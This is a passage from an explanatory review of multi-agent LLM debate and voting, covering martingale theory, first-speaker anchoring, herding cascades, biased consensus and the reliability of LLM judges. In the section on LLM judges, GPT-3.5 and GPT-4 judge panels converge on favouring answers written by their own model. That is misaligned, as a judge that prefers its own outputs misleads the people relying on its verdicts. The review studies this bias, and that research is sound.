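| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 0.750 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 0.375 |

The new probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is, average exactly 0.6. Some debates help and others hurt, but on average an agent is as likely to be right after the exchange as before it. Mathematicians call this process a *martingale*, and a gambler's money in a fair game behaves the same way. Choi and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of rounds, as long as each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it sees.

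The theorem applies to individual agents, not to the group's vote. In the example, the majority vote of the three agents is right 64.8% of the time before the exchange and 64.2% after it. The vote becomes slightly less reliable because the exchange makes the agents more likely to be wrong together, even though each agent is as accurate as before. An early lead can also become entrenched in a single debate, which the average does not show.

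Voting on independent answers, by contrast, improves as the panel grows, as in the Condorcet jury theorem. With more than two options, this works even if each agent is right less than half the time, as long as the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. When each of N agents is right with probability p above one half, Choi and colleagues show that the majority is right with probability at least

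1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

The guarantee is weak for small panels. For five judges that are each right 70% of the time, it gives a minimum accuracy of only 33%, whereas the panel's actual accuracy is 84%. It becomes useful for panels much larger than those in most debates.

### What happened in the experiments

Choi and colleagues compared voting with debate on seven tests, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and commonsense questions. They used five copies of Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows average accuracy over the seven tests when every agent saw every other agent's answer:

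| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the five opening answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Two rounds of debate beat a single agent, but a vote without debate did better than both. After five rounds, Qwen was less accurate than one agent working alone.

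In some tests, however, debate did better than a plain vote. On commonsense questions, Qwen's accuracy was 85.7% after two rounds of debate, compared with 83.0% for a vote. Debate was also slightly better for both models when the agents had to choose the more helpful or less harmful of two texts, much as an LLM judge does. But accuracy on that task stayed between 48% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

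The gap between voting and debate was smaller with better models. With Qwen2.5 32B on school mathematics, voting reached 94.3% and two rounds of debate reached 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the two methods were within about 1.5 percentage points on all four tests.

Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may be due to errors in extracting the agents' final answers. When Choi and colleagues used an older program to extract Qwen's answers on school mathematics, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0%. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

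These results support voting more clearly than the martingale. Choi and colleagues describe individual agents' average accuracy as "essentially flat" over the rounds. That is true of most tests, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% in round 1 to 40.5% in round 5.

A larger fall in accuracy may have happened before the flat stretch begins. One Qwen agent working alone got 81.4% of the arithmetic questions right, while the agents in the debate averaged 54.0% in round 1. On school mathematics, the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%. Choi and colleagues count the vote without debate as round 0, so round 1 seems to follow the first exchange. If so, that exchange made the agents much worse on these two tests, which wouldn't be expected in a fair game.

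They also tested the prediction more directly on formal logic, with agents that each saw only some of the others. They measured the agents' accuracy at one point, ran the next round five times, and compared the results. Accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points across the six comparisons. This is better evidence for the theorem, though it comes from only one test and two small models.

### What would break the balance

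The martingale result depends on agents counting answers without weighing the reasons for them, so right and wrong answers each add one ball to the urn. If agents can recognise good arguments, right answers should count for more. If each right answer in the earlier example adds two balls instead of one, the average chance of being right rises from 60% to 66% after one exchange. The average falls if wrong answers are more persuasive than right ones.

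Findings differ on whether adopting another agent's answer is more often beneficial or harmful. Hao and colleagues found that beneficial adoption was slightly more common among their GPT-4o agents, which would produce a small upward drift. Wynn and colleagues found that harmful adoption was more common in smaller models. A martingale is the special case in which beneficial and harmful adoption cancel out.

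Several papers propose ways to make accuracy rise, on average, from one round to the next. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that this happens if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more likely to be right. Its other proposal, a more diverse set of opening answers, improves the chance of success at the start but leaves average accuracy unchanged between rounds. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a step in which each agent privately criticises what it has read before it updates. If training makes this criticism favour the truth, accuracy rises on average. An experimenter would have to check that these conditions hold, since models can be confidently wrong and can criticise a right answer.

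*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with work by Hu and others, who treat debate as inference about underlying concepts and prove conditions under which it beats a majority vote. The two results are compatible because they start from different assumptions. In Choi and colleagues' model, an agent learns only which answers its peers gave, so the quality of their arguments can't affect its opinion.

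The theorem also requires each agent to hold the same belief, on average, as the agents it sees. This is true for copies of one model that start with the same belief and all see one another. It can fail for different models. It can also fail for identical agents in a ring, because neighbours see different answers and their beliefs drift apart. In a group of different agents, the pooled belief still behaves like a martingale if they all see one another and hold their beliefs equally firmly.

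That last condition fails when an agent is confidently wrong. Suppose one agent's urn has 9 right balls out of 10, and another's has 30 out of 100. Each adds the same two balls, so the proportion of right balls changes much more in the smaller urn. After one exchange, the first agent's expected chance of being right falls from 90% to 85%, while the other's rises only from 30% to 30.6%. Their average drops from 60% to about 58%. A later extension of the model also lets agents weigh their own answers differently from those of their peers.

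Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias towards the truth could achieve by giving the debate program the right answers. Once an agent answered correctly, the program kept that answer fixed. After five rounds, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% in an ordinary debate. Nobody could use this method in practice, so they also tried two rules that use the majority answer in place of the right one. Both improved on ordinary debate, but on average neither did better than the plain vote.

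### Can the first speaker anchor a rational group?

The urn model assumes that all agents answer at once. When they take turns, the order can matter even if every agent follows a reasonable rule. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) studies groups whose members regard one another as equally reliable. After each speaker announces a number, every listener moves halfway towards it. This follows the equal-weight view in philosophy, which holds that you should give an equally reliable person's opinion as much weight as your own.

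With the three judges from earlier, one round goes like this:

| Stage | First judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the first judge says 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| After the second judge says 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| After the third judge says 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

All three now prefer A. If they continue, they settle on 0.63. If they speak in the opposite order, they settle on 0.33 and choose B.

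Only the first judge announces an opinion that the others haven't influenced. Half of the second judge's announced opinion comes from the first, so the third judge hears the first judge's view twice. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that each speaker's starting opinion has twice the weight of the next speaker's. The weights are 4:2:1 for three judges and 16:8:4:2:1 for five, which gives the first of five speakers about 52% of the total weight. Earlier speakers still have more weight if listeners move slightly less than halfway toward what they hear.

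They also simulated groups whose members differed in reliability and tried to estimate how reliable the others were. The first speaker still had an outsized influence in many of these groups, even in one where it was less reliable than everyone else. More precise estimates strengthened this effect when the first speaker was more reliable than most of the group and weakened it when the first speaker was less reliable. Leyva Galano's Munich dissertation likewise found that the first speaker has the advantage in most of the deliberations modelled, and more so when there are more acceptable opinions.

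Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, extended the question from numbers to rankings of three options. Their agents move towards each ranking they hear, by an amount that depends on the speaker's social influence. In simulated groups of 51, the final ranking was closer to the first speaker's original ranking than to the last speaker's by 21.7 points on a 100-point scale. This advantage fell to 10.5 points for the second speaker, 4.8 for the third and 1.5 for the fourth.

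Speaking first mattered more than having the most social influence in all but the smallest groups. In groups of three, a size common in LLM debates, the most influential agent had the closest ranking (or tied for it) in 63.6% of simulations, compared with 54% for the first speaker. The average advantage of speaking first fell from 21.7 points to 4.7 when agents gave their own view at least as much weight as the speaker's.

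Whether these agents are rational is open to dispute. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call theirs "(boundedly) rational", while Rafiee Rad and colleagues describe anchoring "among fully rational agents". By "fully rational" they mean that the agents have no limits on memory or calculation and change their rankings no more than they need to. But an agent could meet that standard and still count the same opinion twice.

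A more careful listener could avoid the mistake. If the third judge knows that the second moved halfway towards 0.9 and now says 0.6, it can work out that the second started at 0.3. It can then give each starting opinion equal weight, so the order of speaking no longer matters. These models therefore show that a group can fall under the first speaker's influence simply because each member treats every statement as fresh evidence, even if no one is careless or biased in the ordinary sense. They don't show that ideal reasoners must fall under that influence.

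Rafiee Rad and colleagues considered having everyone update their opinions at the same time but thought it unrealistic for people, who can't easily ignore what they hear until everyone has spoken. Language models can easily update this way, and already do in simultaneous debates.

Neither model of opinion change includes an exchange of reasons, and language models don't all follow a halfway rule. In the moral debates described earlier, GPT-4.1 tended to follow peers that had just spoken and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't, so the first speaker would have much more influence in a panel of models like GPT-4.1 than in a panel of models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

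## When does a group lock in an early or shared mistake?

A group can settle on a mistake in two ways. Its members may all lean towards the same wrong answer before they exchange anything, which is likely when they run on the same model. Or the first few to answer may be wrong by chance, and the others follow them. The final votes can look identical in both cases. Collecting every agent's answer before it sees the others' protects only against the second, because a shared bias will affect those initial answers too.

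### When the popular answer wins the argument

Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, propose a simple rule for debates between copies of one model. Let p₀ be the probability that a copy gives a certain answer before the debate, and p the probability that it gives that answer now. The copies meet in pairs. If both give the answer, they keep it. If only one does, the pair settles on that answer with probability p₀:

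new p = p² + 2p(1 − p)p₀

The first term is the chance that both copies already give the answer. The second is the chance that they disagree and the answer wins. An answer's persuasiveness therefore depends on how popular it was at the start, and not on whether it is right. Subtracting p from both sides makes the consequence easier to see:

change in p = p(1 − p)(2p₀ − 1)

Support rises in every round if p₀ is above one half and falls in every round if it is below:

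| Round | Answer that starts at 0.4 | Answer that starts at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.694 |
| 3 | 0.264 | 0.736 |
| 10 | 0.074 | 0.926 |

If support for an answer starts at exactly 0.5, it stays there. Otherwise it moves toward 0 if it starts lower and toward 1 if it starts higher, so a right answer that starts at 0.4 loses its support if the debate is long enough. In the urn model described above, by contrast, average support for the right answer doesn't change.

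Oh and colleagues tested the rule on Fibonacci Nim, a game in which two players take stones from a pile and whoever takes the last stone wins. The first player can take any number except the whole pile, and after that each player can take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. Mathematicians have worked out the best move for every position. With 20 stones, for example, the first player should take 2.

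The researchers sampled 20 answers from a model to see how often it chose each move, and compared this with its choices after three rounds of debate. Whenever a move started with more than half the support, it had even more after the debate, whether or not it was the best move. The formula's average error on these results was −2.5%.

The evidence for amplification is stronger than the evidence for its cause. The small average error doesn't show that each prediction was close, because errors above and below the curve cancel out. With only 20 samples, an estimate near 50% also has a standard error of about 11 points. The test had no control group of agents without peers, so some of the rise could come from agents becoming more consistent as they reconsider.

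Amplification also helps when the popular answer is right. GPT-4o picked the best move in ordinary Nim 95% of the time without debate, and the formula predicts that debate will remove most of the remaining errors on such questions.

The idea that similar models form an echo chamber is slightly older. According to Oh and colleagues, Estornell and Liu (2024) had already developed a theory of debate in which models with shared misconceptions produce a flawed majority that suppresses correct minority views. The pairwise rule expresses this effect in numbers that an experimenter can check.

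The proposed remedy, DReaMAD, targets both parts of the formula. The model first restates the problem, writes a general winning strategy and rewrites its own prompt accordingly, to raise p₀ for the right answer. Each agent then debates with a different self-written prompt, to stop the popular answer from winning by default.

The first step helped most models even without a debate. Averaged over four games, it raised the share of best moves from 40% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 50% to 62% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with a prompt that asked only for a reason and a move. GPT-4o's share rose from 41% to 47%, but telling it to think step by step worked just as well. Qwen3-4B didn't improve.

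The win rate against a GPT-4o opponent was 19% higher with the debate included than with ordinary debate. Agents with different prompts also won more games than agents that shared one improved prompt, which suggests that the variety itself helped.

The gains were smaller outside games. On commonsense questions, DReaMAD raised GPT-4o mini's score from 77.4% with ordinary debate to 78.9%, but GPT-4o scored slightly lower with DReaMAD (83.9%) than with ordinary debate (84.3%). The method seems to work best when a model has learned a useful strategy but doesn't apply it unprompted. It had little success with Chomp, a game with no known general winning strategy.

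### A threshold for biased agreement

Under the pairwise rule, any majority grows. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) predicts that a shared bias takes over only when the agents influence one another strongly enough. The theory draws on the physics of magnets, in which many small particles can suddenly line up as the temperature falls.

Suppose every agent chooses A or B. Let m be the share choosing A minus the share choosing B, so it runs from −1 to 1. In the simplest version of the theory, m changes from round to round like this:

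new m = tanh[(λzm + h) / T]

Here λ is how strongly an agent conforms, z is the number of peers it sees, h is the agent's own lean towards A, and T is the sampling temperature (higher values make answers more random). The function tanh is S-shaped and keeps the result between −1 and 1.

The important quantity is λz/T, the social pull relative to the randomness. Suppose each agent alone would choose A 55% of the time, and we keep that individual lean the same while changing only the social pull:

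| Round | Share choosing A, social pull 0.5 | Share choosing A, social pull 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any exchange | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 65% |
| 2 | 59% | 80% |
| 3 | 59% | 93% |
| Eventually | 60% | 98% |

The threshold is about 1. Below it, interaction slightly strengthens a small bias, while above it, interaction turns the same bias into near-unanimity. The change is abrupt in an extremely large group, but debates usually have three to ten agents, and in groups that small, chance makes the change gradual.

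The theory implies that letting each agent see more peers can make the group more likely to lock in a mistake. An experiment by Han and others, which gave seven agents a task about misinformation, fits this. Denser networks agreed faster but had a higher risk of agreeing confidently on a wrong answer, according to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026).

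Okawa tested the threshold with eleven models on two tasks that have no right answer. In one, agents chose between two symbols, such as O and I. In the other, they assigned one of two sets of duties to Jane and the other to John. Okawa could make one symbol slightly more likely by directly adjusting the model's output probabilities. Even a small adjustment led to near-complete agreement at low temperatures, but not at high ones.

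Varying the temperature is an imperfect test of social influence, however, because it also changes how an agent answers alone. A model that picks O 55% of the time at temperature 1 will pick it about 88% of the time at temperature 0.1, even without seeing any peers' answers. Okawa's formula accounts for this, but a chart of final agreement against temperature mixes the two effects. Better evidence comes from groups of Llama 405B at a fixed temperature, which moved further towards agreement from one round to the next, roughly as the formula predicted.

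On the Jane and John task, estimated conformity was positive for Llama and highest for DeepSeek, but negative for the GPT models, which tended to move away from their peers. Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano were nearly unanimous on that task at low temperatures, but this was therefore probably more because each copy made the same choice on its own than because they persuaded one another.

Mixing models weakened the bias but did not remove it. As Okawa varied the push towards one option, groups of three identical agents ended with a net lean between −0.7 and 0.5, while groups of one GPT-4.1, one Llama 405B and one DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Okawa predicted the mixed groups' results fairly closely using estimates from the identical groups alone. The models respond to bias and to peers to different degrees, so the group's average response is less extreme.

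### The same threshold among LLM judges

Okawa also applied the theory to judging. Six copies of GPT-3.5 compared 148 pairs of answers over seven rounds, with one answer in each pair written by GPT-3.5 and the other by GPT-4. Six copies of GPT-4 did the same. Okawa measured bias by how much the judges favoured answers from their own model.

At temperatures below about 0.5, the GPT-3.5 judges converged within a round or two on a strong preference for GPT-3.5's answers, and agreed less with human raters. GPT-4 judges showed the same trend towards GPT-4's answers, but this is weaker evidence of a mistake because GPT-4 is the stronger model and will often have written the better answer.

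These judges saw votes but no explanations. The prompt required them to reply with only the label of the better output, so no judge could point out a flaw that the others had missed. The result applies most directly to panels that share scores or preferences without reasons.

To reduce the bias, Okawa mixed temperatures instead of models, using ten judges at five settings between 1.3 and 1.7. The mixed panel was less biased and agreed better with human raters than a panel at a single temperature. But the original panel had six judges, so the panels being compared may have differed in size as well as variety. Okawa did not test whether a panel of different models would do better at this task.

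### Like-minded agents that change their minds

Both theories predict that agents who start with the same view will hold it more firmly. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reported that agents surrounded by similar opinions became more extreme, but a more recent experiment found the reverse.

In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello (2026) gave two copies of a model the same strong opinion on a political topic and had them exchange 20 messages. They ran 50 conversations for each combination of nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and eight topics, such as gun control and healthcare. They call this setup an echo chamber, regardless of its effect. Neither copy argued the other side, so the researchers counted any change of position as bias in the model.

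Agents often abandoned their assigned view, especially when both started as conservatives. The drift grew stronger as the conversation went on, and questionnaires that test a model for political bias didn't detect it.

This is evidence for the hidden pull that Pokharel and Dantu proposed. The shared starting view came only from an instruction, while the model's training seems to have favoured another position, and the conversation moved towards that position. The first answers from a panel of judges therefore don't fully reveal a shared bias, because a model can follow its marking instructions at the start and revert to its trained preferences later.

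The experiment's design may have strengthened the drift. Another model, Llama 3 70B, classified the opinion in each message, and the program then rewrote the agent's instructions to match that opinion. A single message that sounded moderate could therefore weaken the agent's assigned view for the rest of the conversation. The study also had no condition in which one agent wrote the messages alone, so it doesn't show how much the partner contributed to the drift.

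The agents in these experiments didn't choose whom to listen to. When agents can choose, they may form echo chambers. In *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents*, agents interacted freely and split into camps, and by the end 48.5% to 88.3% of exchanges were between agents with similar opinions. A debate program normally decides who reads whom, so agents can't sort themselves this way.

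### When chance matters more than bias

A shared bias isn't always strong enough to decide the outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied how this depends on group size. In each encounter, two agents each chose between two words, such as "her" and "his", and gained points if they matched. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and the game continued until the whole group used the same word.

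In small groups, early random choices had a large influence. A word with a slight lead quickly entered most agents' memories, so groups of the same model could settle on either word in different runs. In large groups, the random choices averaged out, and a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. The group size at which this happened ranged from 2 agents for one combination of model and word pair to about 10,000 for another.

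Groups sometimes settled on a different word from the one individual agents preferred. Llama 3.1 alone leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay". Testing a model alone would therefore give the wrong prediction for the group. But this game rewards agents for matching each other and has no right answer, so it shows how conventions form more than how judges evaluate evidence.

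### How a cascade locks in a mistake

A group can also lock in an early mistake when each agent is trying to be right. In 1992, Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch explained how sensible people can ignore their own judgement after watching others choose. The same reasoning applies to judges who speak in turn and announce only a verdict.

Suppose each judge, working alone, picks the better of two essays 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each judge states its own view unless one essay is already two votes ahead, in which case it votes for that essay. This rule is reasonable because the earlier formula for independent votes implies that a judge should defer to two equally accurate peers who disagree with it.

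Consider the first two judges:

- Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and everyone after them follows the right answer.
- Both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and everyone after them follows the wrong answer.
- They disagree with probability 0.42. Their votes cancel, and the next two judges are in the same position as the first two.

A split only postpones the decision, so we can ignore it when working out which herd forms in the end. The chance that it is the wrong one is

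0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 = 15.5%

This doesn't depend on how many judges follow. The outcome is fixed after 3.4 votes on average, and later judges add no information. By comparison, the majority of 25 independent judges is wrong about 2% of the time.

A cascade of any length is therefore about as reliable as a vote among five independent judges. A verdict of 25 to none rests on a lead of two independent votes and has a 15.5% chance of being wrong, though someone who sees it may think it almost certain.

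Speaking in turn makes a small panel only slightly less accurate. Under the same rule, five judges who speak in turn reach the wrong majority 18.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% if they vote independently. This fits the earlier finding that speaking order had only a small effect on the accuracy of three-member teams. The gap widens as the panel grows, because each extra independent vote adds information that a vote cast in a cascade doesn't.

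The calculation also assumes that judges see only verdicts. If the third judge explains that Essay A gets the traffic figure wrong, and the fourth checks, later judges can stop following the first two. But real models make overlapping mistakes, so the first two judges will both be wrong more often than 9% of the time.

### Early leads in a population of agents

Hashemi and colleagues tested for cascades by repeating Music Lab, an experiment first run with people. In the original, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let people choose among 48 unknown songs in several separate "worlds". When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, early favourites pulled ahead, and different songs became the most popular in different worlds.

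The new version used 48 computer-generated songs, with titles and lyrics but no sound. Each agent had a made-up age, country and taste in music. It picked four titles, read the lyrics, and decided which of the four to recommend. The agents went in sequence, one turn each, and exchanged no messages, so earlier choices could affect later ones only through the displayed recommendation counts.

For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 worlds:

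- one independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no recommendation counts
- eight worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts beside songs in random order (weak influence)
- eight worlds of 720 agents, who saw the counts with the most recommended songs at the top (strong influence)

In total, this made 168,480 agents. The independent world showed which songs a model's agents liked without social influence.

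To measure how far each influenced world departed from that baseline, they used Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all songs of [share in influenced world × ln(share in influenced world / share in independent world)]

The measure is zero if every song has the same share of recommendations in both worlds. If two songs split the recommendations evenly in the independent world and 80 to 20 in the influenced one, it is 0.19.

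Language models diverged on average about nine times as much as humans under weak influence and four times as much under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as humans.

The researchers also tested how well the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of the remaining 690. The table compares this with how well the songs' popularity in the independent world predicted their popularity under influence. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match:

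| Population | Independent popularity, weak influence | First 30 agents, weak influence | Independent popularity, strong influence | First 30 agents, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, average | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Other models, average | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

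For Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 4% of agents almost completely determined what the rest recommended. Independent popularity hardly mattered.

These correlations probably overstate the influence of the first agents in some models. Even in the independent world, language models concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did. If most agents would choose the same few songs anyway, early choices will predict later ones without causing them. Repeating the calculation with the first 30 agents in the independent world would show how large the overstatement is.

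The variation between worlds is better evidence of a cascade, because those worlds differed only in chance events. Each song received almost the same share of recommendations in two halves of the independent world. In the worlds with influence, the shares varied much more from world to world for every model.

### Do cascades correct themselves?

To test whether groups recover from early mistakes, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and checked which was closer to independent popularity. Among people, the later half was closer in 15 of 16 worlds. Under weak influence, their correlation with independent popularity rose from 0.63 in the first half to 0.77 in the second. Among language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

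More capable models were less susceptible. Across the 13 models, the correlation between divergence and a general capability index was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. Capability itself may not be the cause, since the models also differed in training and size, and the most capable ones were mostly reasoning models. The less susceptible models didn't reliably correct themselves.

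More capable agents may herd in a different way. In *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search* (2026), groups of agents searched for the explanation of a set of results. Agents with more reasoning ability sensibly chose the most informative lines of enquiry, but they tended to choose the same ones, so the group tested fewer different possibilities. The number fell from 25.5 to 11.3 in one task and from 14.2 to 8.8 in another.

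The comparison with humans is rough because people in the original experiment listened to recordings, decided how many to hear, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents choose 12 songs instead of 4, divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main pattern remained. The limit of four may have exaggerated the cascades, because a song can't gain recommendations if no agent selects it.

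It's also unclear whether following the crowd was a mistake. The task was to recommend songs to others, and a song that many agents recommend may well be a safer choice. An experiment by Zhong and others, which Hashemi and colleagues cite, is closer to judging. 100 agents rated a film one after another, each seeing the average of the earlier ratings, and their ratings anchored on that average. But a film has no correct rating either, so this experiment also can't show whether the agents made a mistake.

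### Groups that move towards the truth

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) found that communication helped on questions with right answers. They simulated more than 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The agents worked on competition mathematics problems with two possible answers. Each agent had a worked solution to a different problem, so the agents brought different knowledge. For eight rounds, they answered, sent their neighbours a short message with their answer and one reason, and then answered again. Each agent received messages from "friendly" and "unfriendly" neighbours under separate headings.

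For all four models, groups with an incorrect majority switched to the correct answer more often than groups with a correct majority switched to an incorrect one. The share of groups with a correct majority rose over the rounds, most for GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Qwen.

To explain this, El and colleagues fitted a formula similar to Okawa's, but with separate weights for neighbours who were right and neighbours who were wrong. Adding the effect of having any neighbour to the effect of having a friendly one gives the total pull:

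| Model | Pull of a friendly neighbour with the right answer | Pull of a friendly neighbour with the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.22 | 2.91 | 11% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.30 | 1.16 | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.04 | 1.78 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.12 | 1.81 | 17% |

In every model, right answers were only slightly more persuasive than wrong ones. Wrong answers from friendly neighbours were still persuasive, so a large majority with the wrong answer could outweigh a few agents with the right one.

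These weights describe the data but don't establish a cause. The formula ignores what the messages said, so it can't show that agents recognised better reasons. The study also had no control in which agents answered again without messages. If an agent would have found the right answer on a second attempt anyway, the fitting method could have credited a neighbour who already had it.

On political statements, by contrast, communication made opinions in three of the four models drift to the right, whereas Coppolillo and colleagues saw drift towards liberal positions. The two experiments used different models and characters, and one assigned everyone the same view, so neither direction is a general rule. Both show that discussion can move a group in a particular direction even when there is no right answer.

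The fitted formula also places these communities above Okawa's threshold, in the range where groups tend to form firm opinions. This is consistent with the idea that groups lock in. El and colleagues found that when these groups locked in on a mathematics problem, they chose the right answer more often than expected from their first votes.

### What could reconcile the results?

A small change to the pairwise rule shows how the same process can lead to opposite outcomes. Let p be the share of agents with the right answer, and let r be the probability that the right answer wins when two agents disagree. Then

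change in p = p(1 − p)(2r − 1)

Suppose 40% of agents start with the right answer, and let r be the chance that the right answer wins a disagreement. Under the rule proposed by Oh and colleagues, r equals that initial share, 0.4, and support for the right answer falls to 11% after eight rounds. If a fair coin settles disagreements, r is 0.5 and support stays at 40%. If right answers are slightly more persuasive and r is 0.55, support passes 50% in the fifth round and reaches 60% in the eighth. A small difference in r is enough to determine whether a group corrects a mistake or spreads it to every agent.

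The experiments differ in several ways that could affect r:

| Study | What agents saw | Was there a right answer? | What gained support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Peers' full answers | Yes, but hard to find | The most common move, right or wrong |
| Okawa, judging task | Peers' votes | Human preference | The judges' own model, at low temperatures |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Recommendation counts | No | Songs with an early lead |
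| El and colleagues, mathematics | Peers' answers and one reason each | Yes, one of two options | The right answer |

Reasons may help only when agents can check them, which is easier with two possible answers to a mathematics problem than with a long game. Votes and counts give agents nothing to check. Seeing reasons was not enough for the agents playing Fibonacci Nim, and in the experiment by Hao and colleagues described earlier, right answers had about the same advantage over wrong ones whether or not agents saw their peers' reasoning.

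It could also matter whether agents have different information. Each agent in El and colleagues' mathematics groups had studied a different solution, so a neighbour might provide something new. Copies of one model with the same prompt have much less new information to exchange. El and colleagues also didn't show agents their own earlier answers, which removes a major reason for agents to stick with those answers.

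It's also possible that groups amplified a shared tendency in both cases, and this tendency happened to be right on the mathematics problems. If a model usually solves a problem, a group of its copies may still start with a wrong majority by chance. As the agents keep answering, the group will tend to move toward the model's usual answer, which looks like a search for the truth. On a problem the model usually gets wrong, the same process would lead the group away from the correct answer.

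To test whether debate only amplifies the agents' initial answers, an experimenter could separate the problems that a model usually gets right alone from those it usually gets wrong. If groups still moved towards the right answer on the second set, amplification alone couldn't explain the improvement.

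## Are verdicts reached by debate more reliable than a single judge or a vote?

A judge can be reliable in at least three senses. A *consistent* judge gives the same verdict when something irrelevant changes, such as the order in which it reads two essays. An *unbiased* judge doesn't systematically favor irrelevant features such as length. An *accurate* judge gives the right answer or, where there isn't one, agrees with human raters.

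A judge can meet one of these standards and fail the others. A judge that always picks the longer essay is consistent when the essays swap places, but it is biased towards length and right only when the longer essay is better. One that picks at random has no bias, but its verdict changes half the time when the essays are swapped. A judge can also agree with human raters because it shares their biases.

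Three debating judges may beat one judge only because there are three of them. To find out whether debating helps, an experimenter has to compare the debate with a vote among the same number of judges working separately.

### The early gains

Chan and colleagues tested debate on 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from an open model, Vicuna-13B. The majority view of three human annotators counted as the right verdict. Debate between two agents raised ChatGPT's accuracy as a judge from 53.8% to 60.0%, and GPT-4's from 61.3% to 63.8%.

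On 80 questions, those gains amount to five more correct verdicts for ChatGPT and two more for GPT-4. FairEval, an earlier method for calibrating a single model's judgements, produced only one fewer correct verdict than debate with either model.

In a second test, the agents rated replies in a conversation on four qualities, such as coherence. The average rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means identical rankings, rose from 0.544 to 0.552 for ChatGPT and from 0.658 to 0.684 for GPT-4. But the correlation fell on two qualities for ChatGPT and on one for GPT-4.

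Chan and colleagues found that debate improved little on a single judge when both agents had the same role description, and they concluded that varied roles are essential. But they compared debate only with single judges, so the gain with varied roles could have come from collecting varied opinions rather than from debate.

### Does debate make verdicts more consistent?

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency without needing to know which answers were better. They collected 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to a question twice, once in each order, which gave 30 verdicts. The researchers calculated two measures from these:

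- *Intra-pair instability* is the share of pairs for which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. It runs from 0 to 1.
- *Weak total order violation* is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change before they all fit one ranking, with ties allowed.

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, in whichever order it sees each pair. Its instability is 0, but no ranking fits all its verdicts. Reversing its preference on one pair would make a ranking possible. That reversal counts as two changes because the judge saw the pair twice.

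In practice the second measure adds little. Every unstable pair needs at least one change, so the second measure is always at least 15 times the first, and in the debate tests it was never more than 8% above that minimum. The table therefore gives only the instability. The easy answers came from six models of very different ability, and the hard ones all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model and answers | Single judge, verdict only | Single judge, with explanation | Three-agent debate |
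|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, easy | 0.129 | 0.126 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard | 0.386 | 0.388 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B, easy | 0.180 | 0.162 | 0.261 |
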